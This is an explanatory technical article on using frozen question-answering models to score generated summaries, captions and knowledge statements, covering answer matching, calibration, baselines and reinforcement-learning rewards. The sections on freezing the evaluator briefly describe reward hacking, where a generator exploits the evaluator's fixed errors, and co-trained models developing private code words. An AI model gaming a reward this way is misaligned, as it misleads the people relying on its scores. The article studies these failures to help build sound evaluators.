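# Frozen question-answering models as automatic evaluators of generated text and knowledge

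## What a frozen question-answering evaluator measures

A question-answering (QA) model takes a question in ordinary language, often with a passage of text or a list of options, and returns an answer or a probability for each option. Researchers built these models to answer people's questions, and now also use them to judge text written by another model, such as a summary, an image caption or a piece of background knowledge. A frozen evaluator is a trained model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while it scores the output of another model, called the generator.

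Question-answering evaluators attract interest because the older ways of judging generated text have weaknesses. Human raters are slow, and their ratings are hard to reproduce. Counting the words that a text shares with a reference text is easy, but Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, point out that a sentence about having a vacation in Hawaii and its negation share nearly every word. The answer to "Is the writer on vacation?" is different for each sentence.

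### What the model returns

Some QA models answer by selecting a span, a stretch of the passage they receive. Given a news report that an earthquake struck north of Lucca and the question "Near which city did it strike?", such a model returns "Lucca". *SQuAD* (2016) introduced more than 100,000 questions of this kind about Wikipedia articles. *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering* (2021) notes that span answers are easier to mark than free-form ones because they must be strings from the passage.

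Other models choose among options. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave a model a sentence about clams with a gap before the word "shells", and number words as the options. The model put 0.37 on "no" and only 0.18 on "two". To get such figures, they add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of an option (a token is a word or a piece of one). They call the sum s(a | q), for option a and question q, and rescale so that all the options together come to one:

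P(a | q) = exp s(a | q) / Σ exp s(a′ | q), where the sum runs over every option a′.

Adding the generated statement "Clams have a bivalve shell" before the question raised the model's score for the correct answer, "two", from 0.18 to 0.89. The uplift is the change in the correct answer's score when generated text is added to the input, which here is 0.71.

A free-answer model writes its own reply. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", it may answer "Billy Hill" or "The songwriter was Billy Hill", and both are right. Anyone who uses this format therefore also needs a way to decide whether two wordings give the same answer.

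### Why the parameters stay fixed

Freezing the evaluator keeps scores comparable over time. If it kept learning between March and June, nobody could tell whether a rise in the average score came from better texts or a more lenient evaluator. Freezing also keeps the evaluator from drifting towards the generator. Two models that learn together can raise a shared score by developing conventions that no other model uses, such as a code word for option B. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) froze the QA model in *RAINIER* because they wanted background knowledge that would help many QA models, not only the one used in training.

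Neural networks usually learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the result. Text consists of discrete words, and no small change turns "north" into "south", so an ordinary gradient cannot pass from the evaluator's score back through the text into the generator. Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so the evaluator can be any model that returns one, even if its user cannot inspect its parameters.

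Some designs freeze only part of the evaluator. In *Ask-E* (2026), a model learns to write questions for twelve small frozen models, and its current version also answers the questions as a cross-check. Only the frozen models' answers stay comparable throughout training, because the question writer's weights keep changing.

A frozen model's scores still depend on the wording of the instruction, the order of the options and the sampling settings, so a careful user freezes or controls these too. Even then, scores can still vary slightly. For *CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark for image captions, the researchers ran each candidate QA model three times at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling, and the accuracy of their preferred model still varied by 0.02% between runs.

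Freezing an evaluator also fixes its mistakes. If it accepts an empty but confident phrase once, it will keep accepting it throughout training, so the generator being trained has many chances to find that phrase. The generator can then raise its score without improving what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. *MEMENTO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents that take notes on long inputs, reports that this happened frequently in early experiments with a judging model. It therefore uses a different and much larger model to measure final accuracy.

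### One text, three arrangements

A frozen evaluator can enter the scoring in three ways, and a high score supports a different claim in each.

| Arrangement | Input | Output | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Generated text and questions, often with options | Answers, or a probability for each option | The text supplies what this reader needs for these questions |
| Question-based consistency check | Generated text, its source, and questions to put to both | Similarity of the two sets of answers | The text agrees with its source on the points that the questions touch |
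| Answer grader | Question, reference answer, generated answer | A verdict on whether the answers agree | The generated answer matches the reference |

A generated text might consist of one sentence, "A magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck south of Lucca, and people felt it in Milan." Its source is a news report that Huang and colleagues use as an example. In that report, the earthquake struck north of Lucca, and people felt it as far away as Milan and Florence.

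A reader receives the sentence without the report, and is asked "How strong was the earthquake?" with the options 3.8, 4.8 and 5.8. It picks 4.8, and the sentence gets full marks. The wrong direction doesn't lower the score because no question covers it. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) score image captions by having a text-only model answer multiple-choice questions about a picture from the caption alone. The model's accuracy is the caption's main score. They shuffle the options each time so that a preference for, say, option A cannot favour one caption, and they average over several sampled questions. The frozen model in *SafeCap* (2026) is explicitly told that it cannot see the image and must answer from the description only. Such an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. When the preferred reader in *CaptionQA* was given an empty caption and an option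 to decline to answer, it still chose a different option about 7% of the time.

For the consistency check, a question-writing model turns the key phrases of the sentence into questions, and a QA model answers them from the report. Huang and colleagues describe this procedure in QAGS and FEQA, two checks for summaries. For "How strong was the earthquake?", the answer is 4.8 in both texts. For "Where did it strike?", the answer is "south of Lucca" in the sentence but "north of Lucca" in the report, so the check finds the error that the reader missed. For "Where did people feel it?", the answer is "Milan" in the sentence and "Milan and Florence" in the report, so the sentence is incomplete but not wrong.

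The answer grader treats the sentence as a reply to a question. It should accept the sentence if the question is how strong the earthquake was and the reference is "magnitude 4.8", but reject it if the question is where the earthquake struck and the reference is "north of Lucca". The grader uses the reference answer instead of the news report, so it does not assess anything the reference leaves out. Developers either prompt a general language model to do the grading or train a model specifically for it.

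### Comparing two answers

The consistency check still lacks a number. The two standard ways of producing one come from *SQuAD*, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of tokens, computes precision (the share of the generated answer's tokens that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the generated answer), and combines them:

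F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the generated answer is "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the reference has four tokens and the answer has two, both of which occur in the reference. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several references, its F1 is the highest value among them, and the final score is the average over all questions. People who answered the *SQuAD* test questions reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of their mismatches came from including or omitting nonessential words, as in this example.

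In the earthquake example, "south of Lucca" and "north of Lucca" share two of their three tokens, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is again 0.67. "Milan" against "Milan and Florence" has precision 1 and recall 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. F1 ranks the false answer above the true one. The whole sentence averages 0.72 on F1 and 0.33 on exact match, and neither figure shows that two of its three claims are right.

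Overlap measures can also give no credit to an answer that means the same thing as the reference. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "PRC" and "China", which scores zero on both exact match and F1. The paper also compares these measures with human ratings of answers built on text from four systems, using Somers' D, a rank correlation for which 1 means full agreement. Exact match scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and F1 between 0.67 and 0.77. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another did modestly better than F1, at 0.73 to 0.85. F1 is a tolerable first measure for short answers, but a poor one where a single word reverses the meaning.

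### Useful, consistent, true

Better answer matching would not show whether a score measures a text's usefulness to a particular reader, its consistency with a particular source, or its truth. A text can have any one of these properties without the others.

How useful a text is depends on the model that reads it, so a gain in a question-answering (QA) model's accuracy does not measure the text's value on its own. Liu and colleagues added knowledge from the same generator to the input of two QA models answering a set of school science questions. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.3% for a model that had not been trained on the task, and from 81.8% to 84.0% for one that had.

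Consistency is judged only against a source. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency measures, calls a text consistent if all its factual information agrees with the source, whether or not that information is true. In one of its examples, a summary gives a dead activist's age as 87, while the report gives it as 92. If the report had been wrong about her age, a summary with the right age would still count as inconsistent. Huang and colleagues distinguish claims that contradict the source from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. The second group can include true facts from elsewhere.

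A false statement can still lead a QA model to the right answer. Liu and colleagues asked a model how many legs an easel can have, other than four. It chose "two", but after it was given the generated statement "A tripod is a kind of easel", it chose "three", which is correct. The statement is backwards, since some easels are tripods but a camera tripod is not an easel. It presumably helped because it added a word for a three-legged object to the input. The probability of "three" rose only from 0.45 to 0.46, so the statement is a full success when measured by accuracy but produces almost no uplift.

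In early work, statements that corrected a model's answer were often false or unhelpful. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, showed human judges statements that had turned a wrong prediction into a right one. The judges found about 60% factually correct and only about 40% helpful. The researchers suggest that unhelpful statements may raise an answer's score just by adding related words. With a stronger generator, Liu and colleagues found that human judges rated 93% of such corrective statements helpful. Truth and usefulness are related to some degree, and better generators may bring them closer, but the question-answering model's score has no term for truth.

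Factual accuracy and answer accuracy can rank systems in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues compared passages retrieved from Wikipedia with passages written by ChatGPT as background for the same questions. External evidence supported 97.8% of the retrieved material and 83.6% of the generated material, but final answers were correct 36.9% of the time with retrieval and 43.4% with generation. For a question about acid rain, one retrieved passage accurately described ice pellets. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the models date from 2023 and an automatic checker scored factuality, but an accurate passage about the wrong subject will not help a newer model either.

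Measuring more than one of these properties therefore requires more than one score. *ConTra* (2026) trains a generator to write short introductions that help a search system find passages. It scores each introduction's usefulness for search and separately uses a frozen judge to check the introduction against the surrounding source text.

### From score to reward

Any of these scores can also be used to train the generator by reinforcement learning. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version, which treats writing an answer as a single step. The generator, called the policy, receives an input x and produces a text y with probability π(y | x). The evaluator then returns a numerical reward r. Training tries to maximize the expected reward, which is the average reward over texts sampled from the policy.

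The policy update changes the generator's parameters so that texts with high rewards become more probable. Yang and colleagues and *MEMENTO* both use GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. If four captions of one picture earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the group's average is 0.5. The update makes the 0.9 caption more probable and the 0.1 caption less probable, while the two 0.5 captions have no effect. If all four rewards were equal, however high, the generator would learn nothing from them. The evaluator only supplies the rewards, and its own parameters don't change.

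Left to itself, this procedure may carry the generator into odd or broken language that happens to score well. A common restraint is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). In the form that Liu and colleagues used for Rainier, the reward becomes

R = r − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the generator as it stood at the start of this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a text has become seven times as probable as it was at the start, the deduction is 0.1 × 1.95, or about 0.2. A text whose probability has not changed loses nothing. The penalty measures distance and takes no account of quality, so a real improvement and a trick that lie equally far from the starting model lose the same amount.

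## Choosing and training the question-answering model before freezing it

A frozen evaluator keeps its mistakes, so its builder has to find them before freezing it. Many of these mistakes come from the type of model and its training data.

### Which model to freeze

A span extractor is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on data such as SQuAD's questions and passages. It can return only words that occur in the passage, so facts it learned elsewhere help it little, which is an advantage in an evaluator. For the same reason, it cannot answer yes/no questions or questions whose answers the text implies without stating.

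A multiple-choice model reads the text, the question and one option together and gives that option a single score. A softmax (the rescaling by exponentials used for the clam example) turns the scores of all the options into probabilities. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained BERT models of this kind as judges in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. The model doesn't have to write the option out, so there are no token probabilities to add up, but it can't answer questions that come without options.

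In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) trained one model to answer questions in all the common formats. They started from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a text-to-text language model, and trained it on eight datasets: SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 for spans; NarrativeQA for free answers about stories; RACE, ARC, OpenBookQA and MCTest for multiple choice; and BoolQ for yes/no questions. To keep the large datasets from dominating, they sampled so that each dataset supplied the same share of an average batch. MCTest has about 1,400 training questions and SQuAD 2.0 has 130,000, so a single MCTest question came up about ninety times as often as a single SQuAD 2.0 question.

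The input always has the same layout, with the question first, then any options, then any passage. The earthquake sentence used earlier would go in as

`How strong was the earthquake? \n (A) 3.8 (B) 4.8 (C) 5.8 \n A magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck south of Lucca, and people felt it in Milan.`

and the right output is "4.8". No label identifies the format, so the model has to infer it from the input. An evaluator's builder can put generated text where the passage would go, as Liu and colleagues did with the statements that Rainier wrote.

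On twelve datasets that it had not trained on, UnifiedQA averaged 60.7, while versions trained on only one format averaged between 24.2 (yes/no) and 45.8 (free answers). These averages mix accuracy with overlap measures, and UnifiedQA's scores varied widely between datasets. It scored 76.2 on CommonsenseQA, where the best model trained on that dataset had reached 79.1. On DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic, it scored 32.5, against 89.1 for the best model trained on DROP. As an evaluator, it would therefore have given little credit to a text that helps only readers who can do arithmetic. Published figures for the largest version also overstate how well smaller versions perform. The 0.77-billion-parameter UnifiedQA that Liu and colleagues froze scored 61.4% on CommonsenseQA.

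Khashabi and colleagues also removed one dataset at a time from the mixture. Removing BoolQ lowered the BoolQ score from 90.2 to 8.3, while most other scores moved by a point or less. They conclude that a fairly small mixture is enough if it includes every format. A question-answering model that will be given yes/no questions should therefore be trained on some.

More recent projects tend to skip this training and freeze an instruction-tuned language model, a general model that its developers have already trained to follow written requests. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) freeze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and have it answer the same question from different retrieved passages. They repeat this with two Qwen models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. In *Less Is More* (2025), a frozen language model reads a generated summary followed by a question, and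 the summary's reward is based on how well the model's answer matches the reference.

Since reinforcement learning needs only a score, the reader can also be a commercial model accessible only over the internet. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to put highlight tags around important passages in a long text, and the only reward is how well a frozen model then does the task. But the provider of a remote evaluator may replace the model, so it would no longer be frozen, and the interface may not return token probabilities, which are needed to compute an uplift. A small open model avoids both problems, even if it is much weaker than the strongest systems.

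### Training on questions without an answer

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its passage, so a model can do well by returning the span that looks most related to the question, without checking that the passage supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the example of a paragraph about wildlife law that mentions a 1937 treaty on whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A model that always finds an answer may return "Bald Eagle Protection Act" when asked for the name of the treaty.

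An evaluator with this defect can credit a text with facts that it lacks. If a summary leaves out where an earthquake struck but mentions Milan, the reader answers "Milan", and if that matches the reference, the summary scores a point. In a consistency check, the defect makes it harder to distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't mention it, because the reader extracts an answer from both.

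SQuAD 2.0 addressed this problem with 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to be unanswerable from the paragraph. Each question is on the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph contains a decoy, a wrong answer of the right type. These questions make up a third of the training set (43,498 questions). The models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested also predict the probability that a question has no answer, and they abstain when it exceeds a threshold chosen on separate development data. The best model scored 66.3 F1, while the same design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they returned the exact decoy about half the time.

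These models are long out of date. Two years later, UnifiedQA reached 89.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development questions, but only because its training mixture included SQuAD 2.0. When Khashabi and colleagues removed that dataset, the score fell to 47.3, while the score on the original SQuAD rose from 93.4 to 95.3. Half of the SQuAD 2.0 development questions have no answer, so a model that never abstains and gets about 95% of the others right would score about 47. The ability to abstain probably explains the two-point difference on the original SQuAD, since a model that can abstain will sometimes do so on a question that has an answer.

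Unanswerable questions can be made automatically, for example by pairing a question with another paragraph of the same article, or by swapping a name or a number. Rajpurkar and colleagues found both kinds much easier to detect than unanswerable questions written by crowdworkers. Their best model scored 83.0 and 89.6 on data with the automatic questions, but 67.6 on data with the crowdworkers' questions. A model that has passed only the easier test may still be misled by a plausible wrong answer. However, 7 of the 100 crowdworkers' questions that the researchers checked did have an answer.

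A multiple-choice reader's option probabilities always add up to one, so it can abstain only if one of the options is "the text does not say". An instruction-tuned reader needs a line in its prompt that covers missing answers. The prompt in *SafeCap* doesn't tell the frozen model what to do when a description lacks the answer. A simple way to test whether a reader abstains is to delete the relevant fact from each text in a set and ask the same questions again. If the reader still answers most of them, and as confidently as before, it is unsuitable for testing whether a text contains a given fact.

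### Turning token probabilities into an option score

A question-answering model that generates text gives a probability for each token, and its user has to combine these into one score per answer option. Khashabi and colleagues avoided this by having UnifiedQA write an answer and picking the option that shared the most tokens with it. This method gives no probability for each option, so it cannot show when a text makes the right answer more likely without changing the model's choice.

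Liu and colleagues instead score an option a by the mean log-probability of its tokens:

S(a | q) = (1 / |a|) Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁), where the sum runs over the tokens i = 1 … |a|.

|a| is the number of tokens in the option, aᵢ is its i-th token, and q is the reader's full input, including any generated text. The softmax then turns these scores into option probabilities, as it did with the sums in the clam example.

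The Rainier paper prints the formula for S with a minus sign before the logarithm. Under the paper's rule that the answer with the highest S wins, the formula as printed would select the least probable answer. An implementer should leave the sign out.

Dividing by length, instead of simply adding up, can change the winner. Suppose the question is what makes a compass needle point north, and a reader assigns the following (invented) token probabilities to three options:

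| Option | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | P from the sum | Mean of logs, S | P from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gravity | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.63 | −2.30 | 0.14 |
| ocean tides | 0.02, 0.20 | −5.52 | 0.03 | −2.76 | 0.09 |
| the Earth's magnetic field | 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.95 | −2.91 | 0.34 | −0.58 | 0.77 |

Each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one, so the sum penalizes the right answer for having five tokens, and "gravity" scores highest. The mean removes that penalty, and the right answer then scores highest by a wide margin.

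The mean is biased too, because a long option may contain tokens that are easy to predict from the first few. If the first option read "gravity of the Earth", with token probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70, its S would be −0.88 instead of −2.30. Its weight in the softmax, exp S, would rise from 0.10 to 0.41, although the answer is the same and still wrong. It is best to write options of similar length and to check, on questions with known answers, whether the reader picks the longest option more often than it is correct. Asking the reader for the option's letter avoids this bias, since every letter is one token, but makes the order of the options matter more.

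### Withholding the text

The answer-only baseline is the reader's accuracy when it gets the questions without the text. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured it on well-known datasets by replacing the passages with random material. In one dataset, the model has to fill in a word missing from a sentence in a children's book, given the preceding twenty sentences. When the missing word was a verb, their model got 52.5% right with the passage and 55.7% without it. On SQuAD, another model's F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage, and it was 14.8 when the passage was real but the question was random.

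If a model answers a set of questions as well without the text as with it, its answers to those questions cannot be used to judge texts, however high both scores are. The questions may be at fault, so a builder can try new ones before giving up on the model. The result for one model doesn't carry over to another. The model that scored 4.0 on SQuAD could only pick spans out of a gibberish passage. Ordinary language models that write their own answers can do far better. One with 3 billion parameters answered 39.7% of SQuAD's questions correctly with no passage, according to *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026).

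Multiple-choice questions can give away even more, because the options alone can reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a dataset that its makers had cleaned to reduce such shortcuts. On MMLU, a broad test that draws on human exams, it got 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which a language model wrote extra wrong options, it got 41%, where guessing gives 10%. The MMLU-Pro result is especially relevant to evaluators, because many of them use questions and options that a language model wrote. Yang and colleagues use language models to write questions about pictures, and filter the questions to reduce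 leakage through the wording.

The fine-tuned model shows that shortcuts exist, but a given reader may not use them. The same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options without fine-tuning it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, add that a model that succeeds without the question is not necessarily using a shallow shortcut, since reasoning models sometimes work out the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026) tests for this by prompting a model to answer from the options and guess the question, then using another prompt to compare the guess with the original. How the model succeeds matters a good deal in an exam of the model itself. It matters much less for a frozen reader, because the text cannot improve accuracy on a question that the reader already gets right without it.

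The baseline test, in which the model answers without its documents, should require a guess, because a model that is allowed to decline can appear to lack knowledge it has. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model that could reply "Not enough context" gave no correct answers without its documents on any of the benchmarks. When asked for its best guess, it recovered most of the correct answers on the KILT benchmark, though almost none on LOONG, a long-document benchmark.

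*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, drops any question that at least two of three models answer correctly without the text, which removed 190 of its 1,604 questions. It instructed the models to abstain when unsure, so the number of guessable questions may be higher. Screening with other models is also a poor substitute for testing the reader that will do the scoring, because that reader may have stored different facts.

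A builder can label the guessable questions instead of discarding them. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) labels each question by how a small model answers it without the documents. The model answered 175 of the 1,386 questions correctly and gave no recognizable answer to 1,131. The researchers then checked whether their results held for those 1,131. They call the label a proxy, since failing to recall a fact once doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

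### Overlap with the reader's training data

A reader trained on the evaluation questions may have learned the answers, in which case even a useful text may not improve its score. Liu and colleagues found no gain from Rainier's statements on OpenBookQA, ARC and AI2Science, and they suspect this is because UnifiedQA had already trained on all three. They didn't test that explanation with a reader that lacked the training. Even so, a gain of zero on such data is weak evidence about the text's usefulness, and the simplest rule is not to test a reader on any dataset it has trained on.

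The check is easy for UnifiedQA, whose eight datasets are public, but the developer of a current language model may not publish its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) also argues that broad pretraining can cover the facts a benchmark asks about even if the data contains none of its questions, and that conventional checks for copied strings cannot detect this. Forcing the model to guess without the text detects at least some of it. Questions about events after the reader's training ended are safer still. *OKBench* (2025) builds its questions from fresh articles, and human annotators who tried to answer before reading the article got only 10% right.

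### Calibration

A softmax probability is a normalized score. It is calibrated only if the reader is right about 80% of the time when it gives 0.8, and likewise at other levels. Expected calibration error measures how far the reader is from this. It is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within bins of answers grouped by confidence, averaged across bins and weighted by the number of answers in each. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers in one bin with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 75% right, and 40 answers in another with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 55% right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

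An average over ordinary texts can miss the failure that matters most for an evaluator, which is high confidence after reading something false. Hsu and colleagues studied a common rule for choosing among several answers from a frozen reader, which is to keep the answer with the lowest entropy, meaning the one whose token probabilities are least spread out. The rule raised mean F1 to 0.515, from 0.477 when using only the passage that the search system ranked first. But 59.6% of the chosen answers matched no reference exactly, though some of those were correct in different words. The rule also chose an answer based on a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a random choice, because the misleading passages made the reader slightly more confident than the others did.

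A builder should therefore measure the model's confidence on false texts as well as true ones, for instance by changing 4.8 to 5.8 in the earthquake sentence. The answer should change to 5.8, because an answer of 4.8 would not be based on the text. High confidence in 5.8 is acceptable if the score is only meant to show what the text conveys. But if the model is at least as confident on false texts as on true ones, its confidence can't also serve as evidence that a text is true.

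### Wording and option order

Hsu and colleagues then showed how much an instruction can affect a model's answers when its parameters are fixed. They used reinforcement learning to find one short string to insert between the passage and the question. With it, mean F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.534, and the share of answers from misleading passages fell from 30.3% to 26.0%. They searched for a string with a strong effect, so an ordinary rewording would probably change less. Still, a generator might be credited with a gain of about two points of F1, so a builder who changes the prompt between two measurements could mistake the prompt's effect for an improvement in the generator.

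Option order can mislead in the same way. Suppose a reader can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks option A for the rest. It scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, but 100% if they are all in position A. Evaluators can test for this by asking each question four times, with every option appearing once in every position, and counting how often the reader picks the same content. Shuffling the options, as Yang and colleagues do, removes the systematic error, but the guesses still add noise.

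The acceptable amount of instability depends on the size of the difference the evaluator has to detect. If a good text is expected to add five points of accuracy, but harmless changes of wording or order still move the average by six points after shuffling and repetition, the evaluator is unusable for that purpose. It also helps to check whether a few texts of known quality keep their ranking under these changes, because a shift that affects every text equally doesn't change how they compare.

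### How large the reader should be

A reader that is too weak cannot use a good text, so even a generator that wrote perfect texts would look mediocre. In *OKBench*, accuracy with the right article in the input rises with model size and nears its ceiling above roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. Models of about 1 billion parameters did clearly worse on the same articles. This threshold applies to fairly direct questions about articles and to models from 2025, so harder reading tasks may require larger models, and newer models may need fewer parameters.

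A larger question-answering model has usually stored more answers, and the text being evaluated can't help it with questions it can already answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* gives a rough indication of how this stored knowledge grows with size. Without the passage, its ordinary models answered 11.2% of SQuAD's questions at 135 million parameters, 33.4% at 1.7 billion and 39.7% at 3 billion.

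Two measurements capture both problems: accuracy without any text, and accuracy with a text that certainly contains the answer. The difference between them is the range available for measuring how much a generated text helps, so a reader with a difference close to zero is unsuitable, whether it is weak or strong. A weak reader that goes from 10% to 45% has a range of 35 points, and a strong one that goes from 70% to 98% has 28. A reader that goes from 25% to 95% has 70 and is the best evaluator of the three, although it isn't the best at answering questions. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Rainier, whose statements helped most when the reader was weak but better than trivial.

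A model may be able to read well without having memorized the answers. *Knowledgeless Language Models* trained models on anonymized text so that they would learn few facts. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 1.9% of the SQuAD questions without a passage, down from 39.7%. On questions with a passage, the knowledgeless models were also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.091 against 0.128. These models are small, though, and a model without background facts would be a poor judge of text that depends on them.

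Builders can also anonymize the questions and texts instead of changing the reader. The CNN dataset, which pairs news articles with fill-in-the-blank questions, replaces the names of people and places with neutral markers, so remembering the news helps little. Kaushik and Lipton found that a model scored 77.8% on the dataset when given the article and 25.6% without it.

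## Scoring background knowledge by its effect on answers

A statement of background knowledge usually has no source or reference version to check it against. The direct way to score it is to add it to a question and see how the question-answering model's answer changes. Researchers first used this effect to choose among statements from an untrained generator, and later as a reward for training one.

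### Choosing among statements

Shwartz and colleagues introduced the untrained procedure, called self-talk, in 2020. They wrote a few question openings for each dataset, such as "What is the purpose of". Given the test question's context, a language model completes each opening five times and then writes ten answers to each completed question. For a puzzle about whether Brett or Ian took longer to find a job, one answer is "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs". The procedure adds these answers, called clarifications, to the test question one at a time, and a scoring model computes how probable the text is with each option filled in. An option's final score is its highest score over all the clarifications, and the procedure chooses the option with the highest final score.

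The benefit depended heavily on the dataset. With the scoring model unchanged, self-talk raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.5% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and from 53% to 66% on the development questions of COPA, a small set about causes and effects. It made almost no difference on WinoGrande, which asks whom or what a sentence refers to, and it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 34.0% to 26.9%.

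The researchers also examined clarifications that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. About 12% of these supported a different but defensible answer. For example, one question asked what people usually feel when falling in love, and the clarification was "Suffering from unrequited love". "Suffering" was one of the options, so the question was at least partly at fault. A drop in accuracy is therefore not always evidence against the clarification.

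Generated knowledge prompting, which Liu and colleagues proposed a year later, does not use the question openings. The prompt contains five questions from the dataset, each with a helpful statement that a person wrote, and GPT-3 then generates 20 statements for a new question. The human-written statements provide facts from which the answer can be inferred, but do not state it. For "penguins have [blank] wings", the statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. "Penguins have two wings" would be a poor example because it leaves nothing to infer.

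The reader then answers the question once without any statement and once with each statement, and the method keeps the most confident answer:

â = the option a with the largest value of max P(a | qₘ), where m runs from 0 to M.

Here q₀ is the bare question, qₘ is the question with statement m, and M is the number of statements. In an invented example, the reader gives "two" a probability of 0.45 and "four" 0.55 for the bare penguin question. Adding "Birds have two wings" raises "two" to 0.80, and adding "Penguins swim with their two wings" instead raises it to 0.85. With "Many insects have four wings", which is true but irrelevant, "four" gets 0.97. The rule picks "four" because 0.97 is the highest probability across all the inputs. Averaging over the four inputs would have picked "two", with 0.53 against 0.47 for "four".

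Relying on one confident answer worked best in practice, although it looks risky in this example. On QASC, a set of school science questions, it reached 58.3% accuracy, against 56.3% for averaging the probabilities and 55.9% for multiplying them. Averaging may do worse because most of the 20 statements have little effect and dilute the one that helps. Accuracy rose with the number of statements up to 20 and then began to fall, perhaps because the additional statements added noise.

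A gain in accuracy doesn't show that knowledge caused it, because any added text changes the reader's input. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the same untrained reader, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, several other kinds of text from GPT-3:

| Text added to the question | QASC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 39.9% |
| Random sentences | 49.4% | 21.8% |
| Continuations of the question | 55.8% | 42.5% |
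| GPT-3's own answers to the question | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Generated knowledge statements | 58.3% | 47.3% |

On QASC, GPT-3's statements raised accuracy by ten points, but text it wrote by simply continuing the question produced about three quarters of that gain. Someone who had compared the statements only with no text would have credited the whole gain to the knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3's bare answers helped more than its statements, so a generator could score higher there by answering the question than by explaining anything. The science facts that QASC's makers used to write its questions raised the same reader's accuracy to 76.9%, which shows how much more a good text could have achieved.

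Larger generators also improved answers more. On NumerSense, the dataset of missing number words that includes the clam question, statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added 10.5 points and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version added 5.0. Versions with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer gave no significant improvement, so small models would need training to supply useful knowledge.

### Rainier's two stages of training

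Rainier (2022) is a T5-large model with 0.77 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues trained to write one short statement about a multiple-choice question. Nobody had written ideal statements for the questions, so in the first stage Rainier learned to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which wrote up to 20 for each question in eight datasets. Nobody checked whether these statements were true or useful. Their purpose was to teach Rainier what a statement of knowledge looks like.

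In the second stage, Rainier generated its own statements and was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), using rewards from a frozen UnifiedQA-large, which also has 0.77 billion parameters. The reward arrives only when a statement is complete, so PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished statement. PPO uses changes in this prediction to credit individual tokens, making a token more probable in that position if the prediction rises after it and less probable if the prediction falls.

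PPO also limits how much one update can change the generator. It compares each token's probability with its probability under a slightly older copy of the generator, and with Rainier's settings it gives no further credit once a helpful token has become 20% more probable. Throughout training, the KL penalty described earlier keeps Rainier close to the model that the imitation stage produced.

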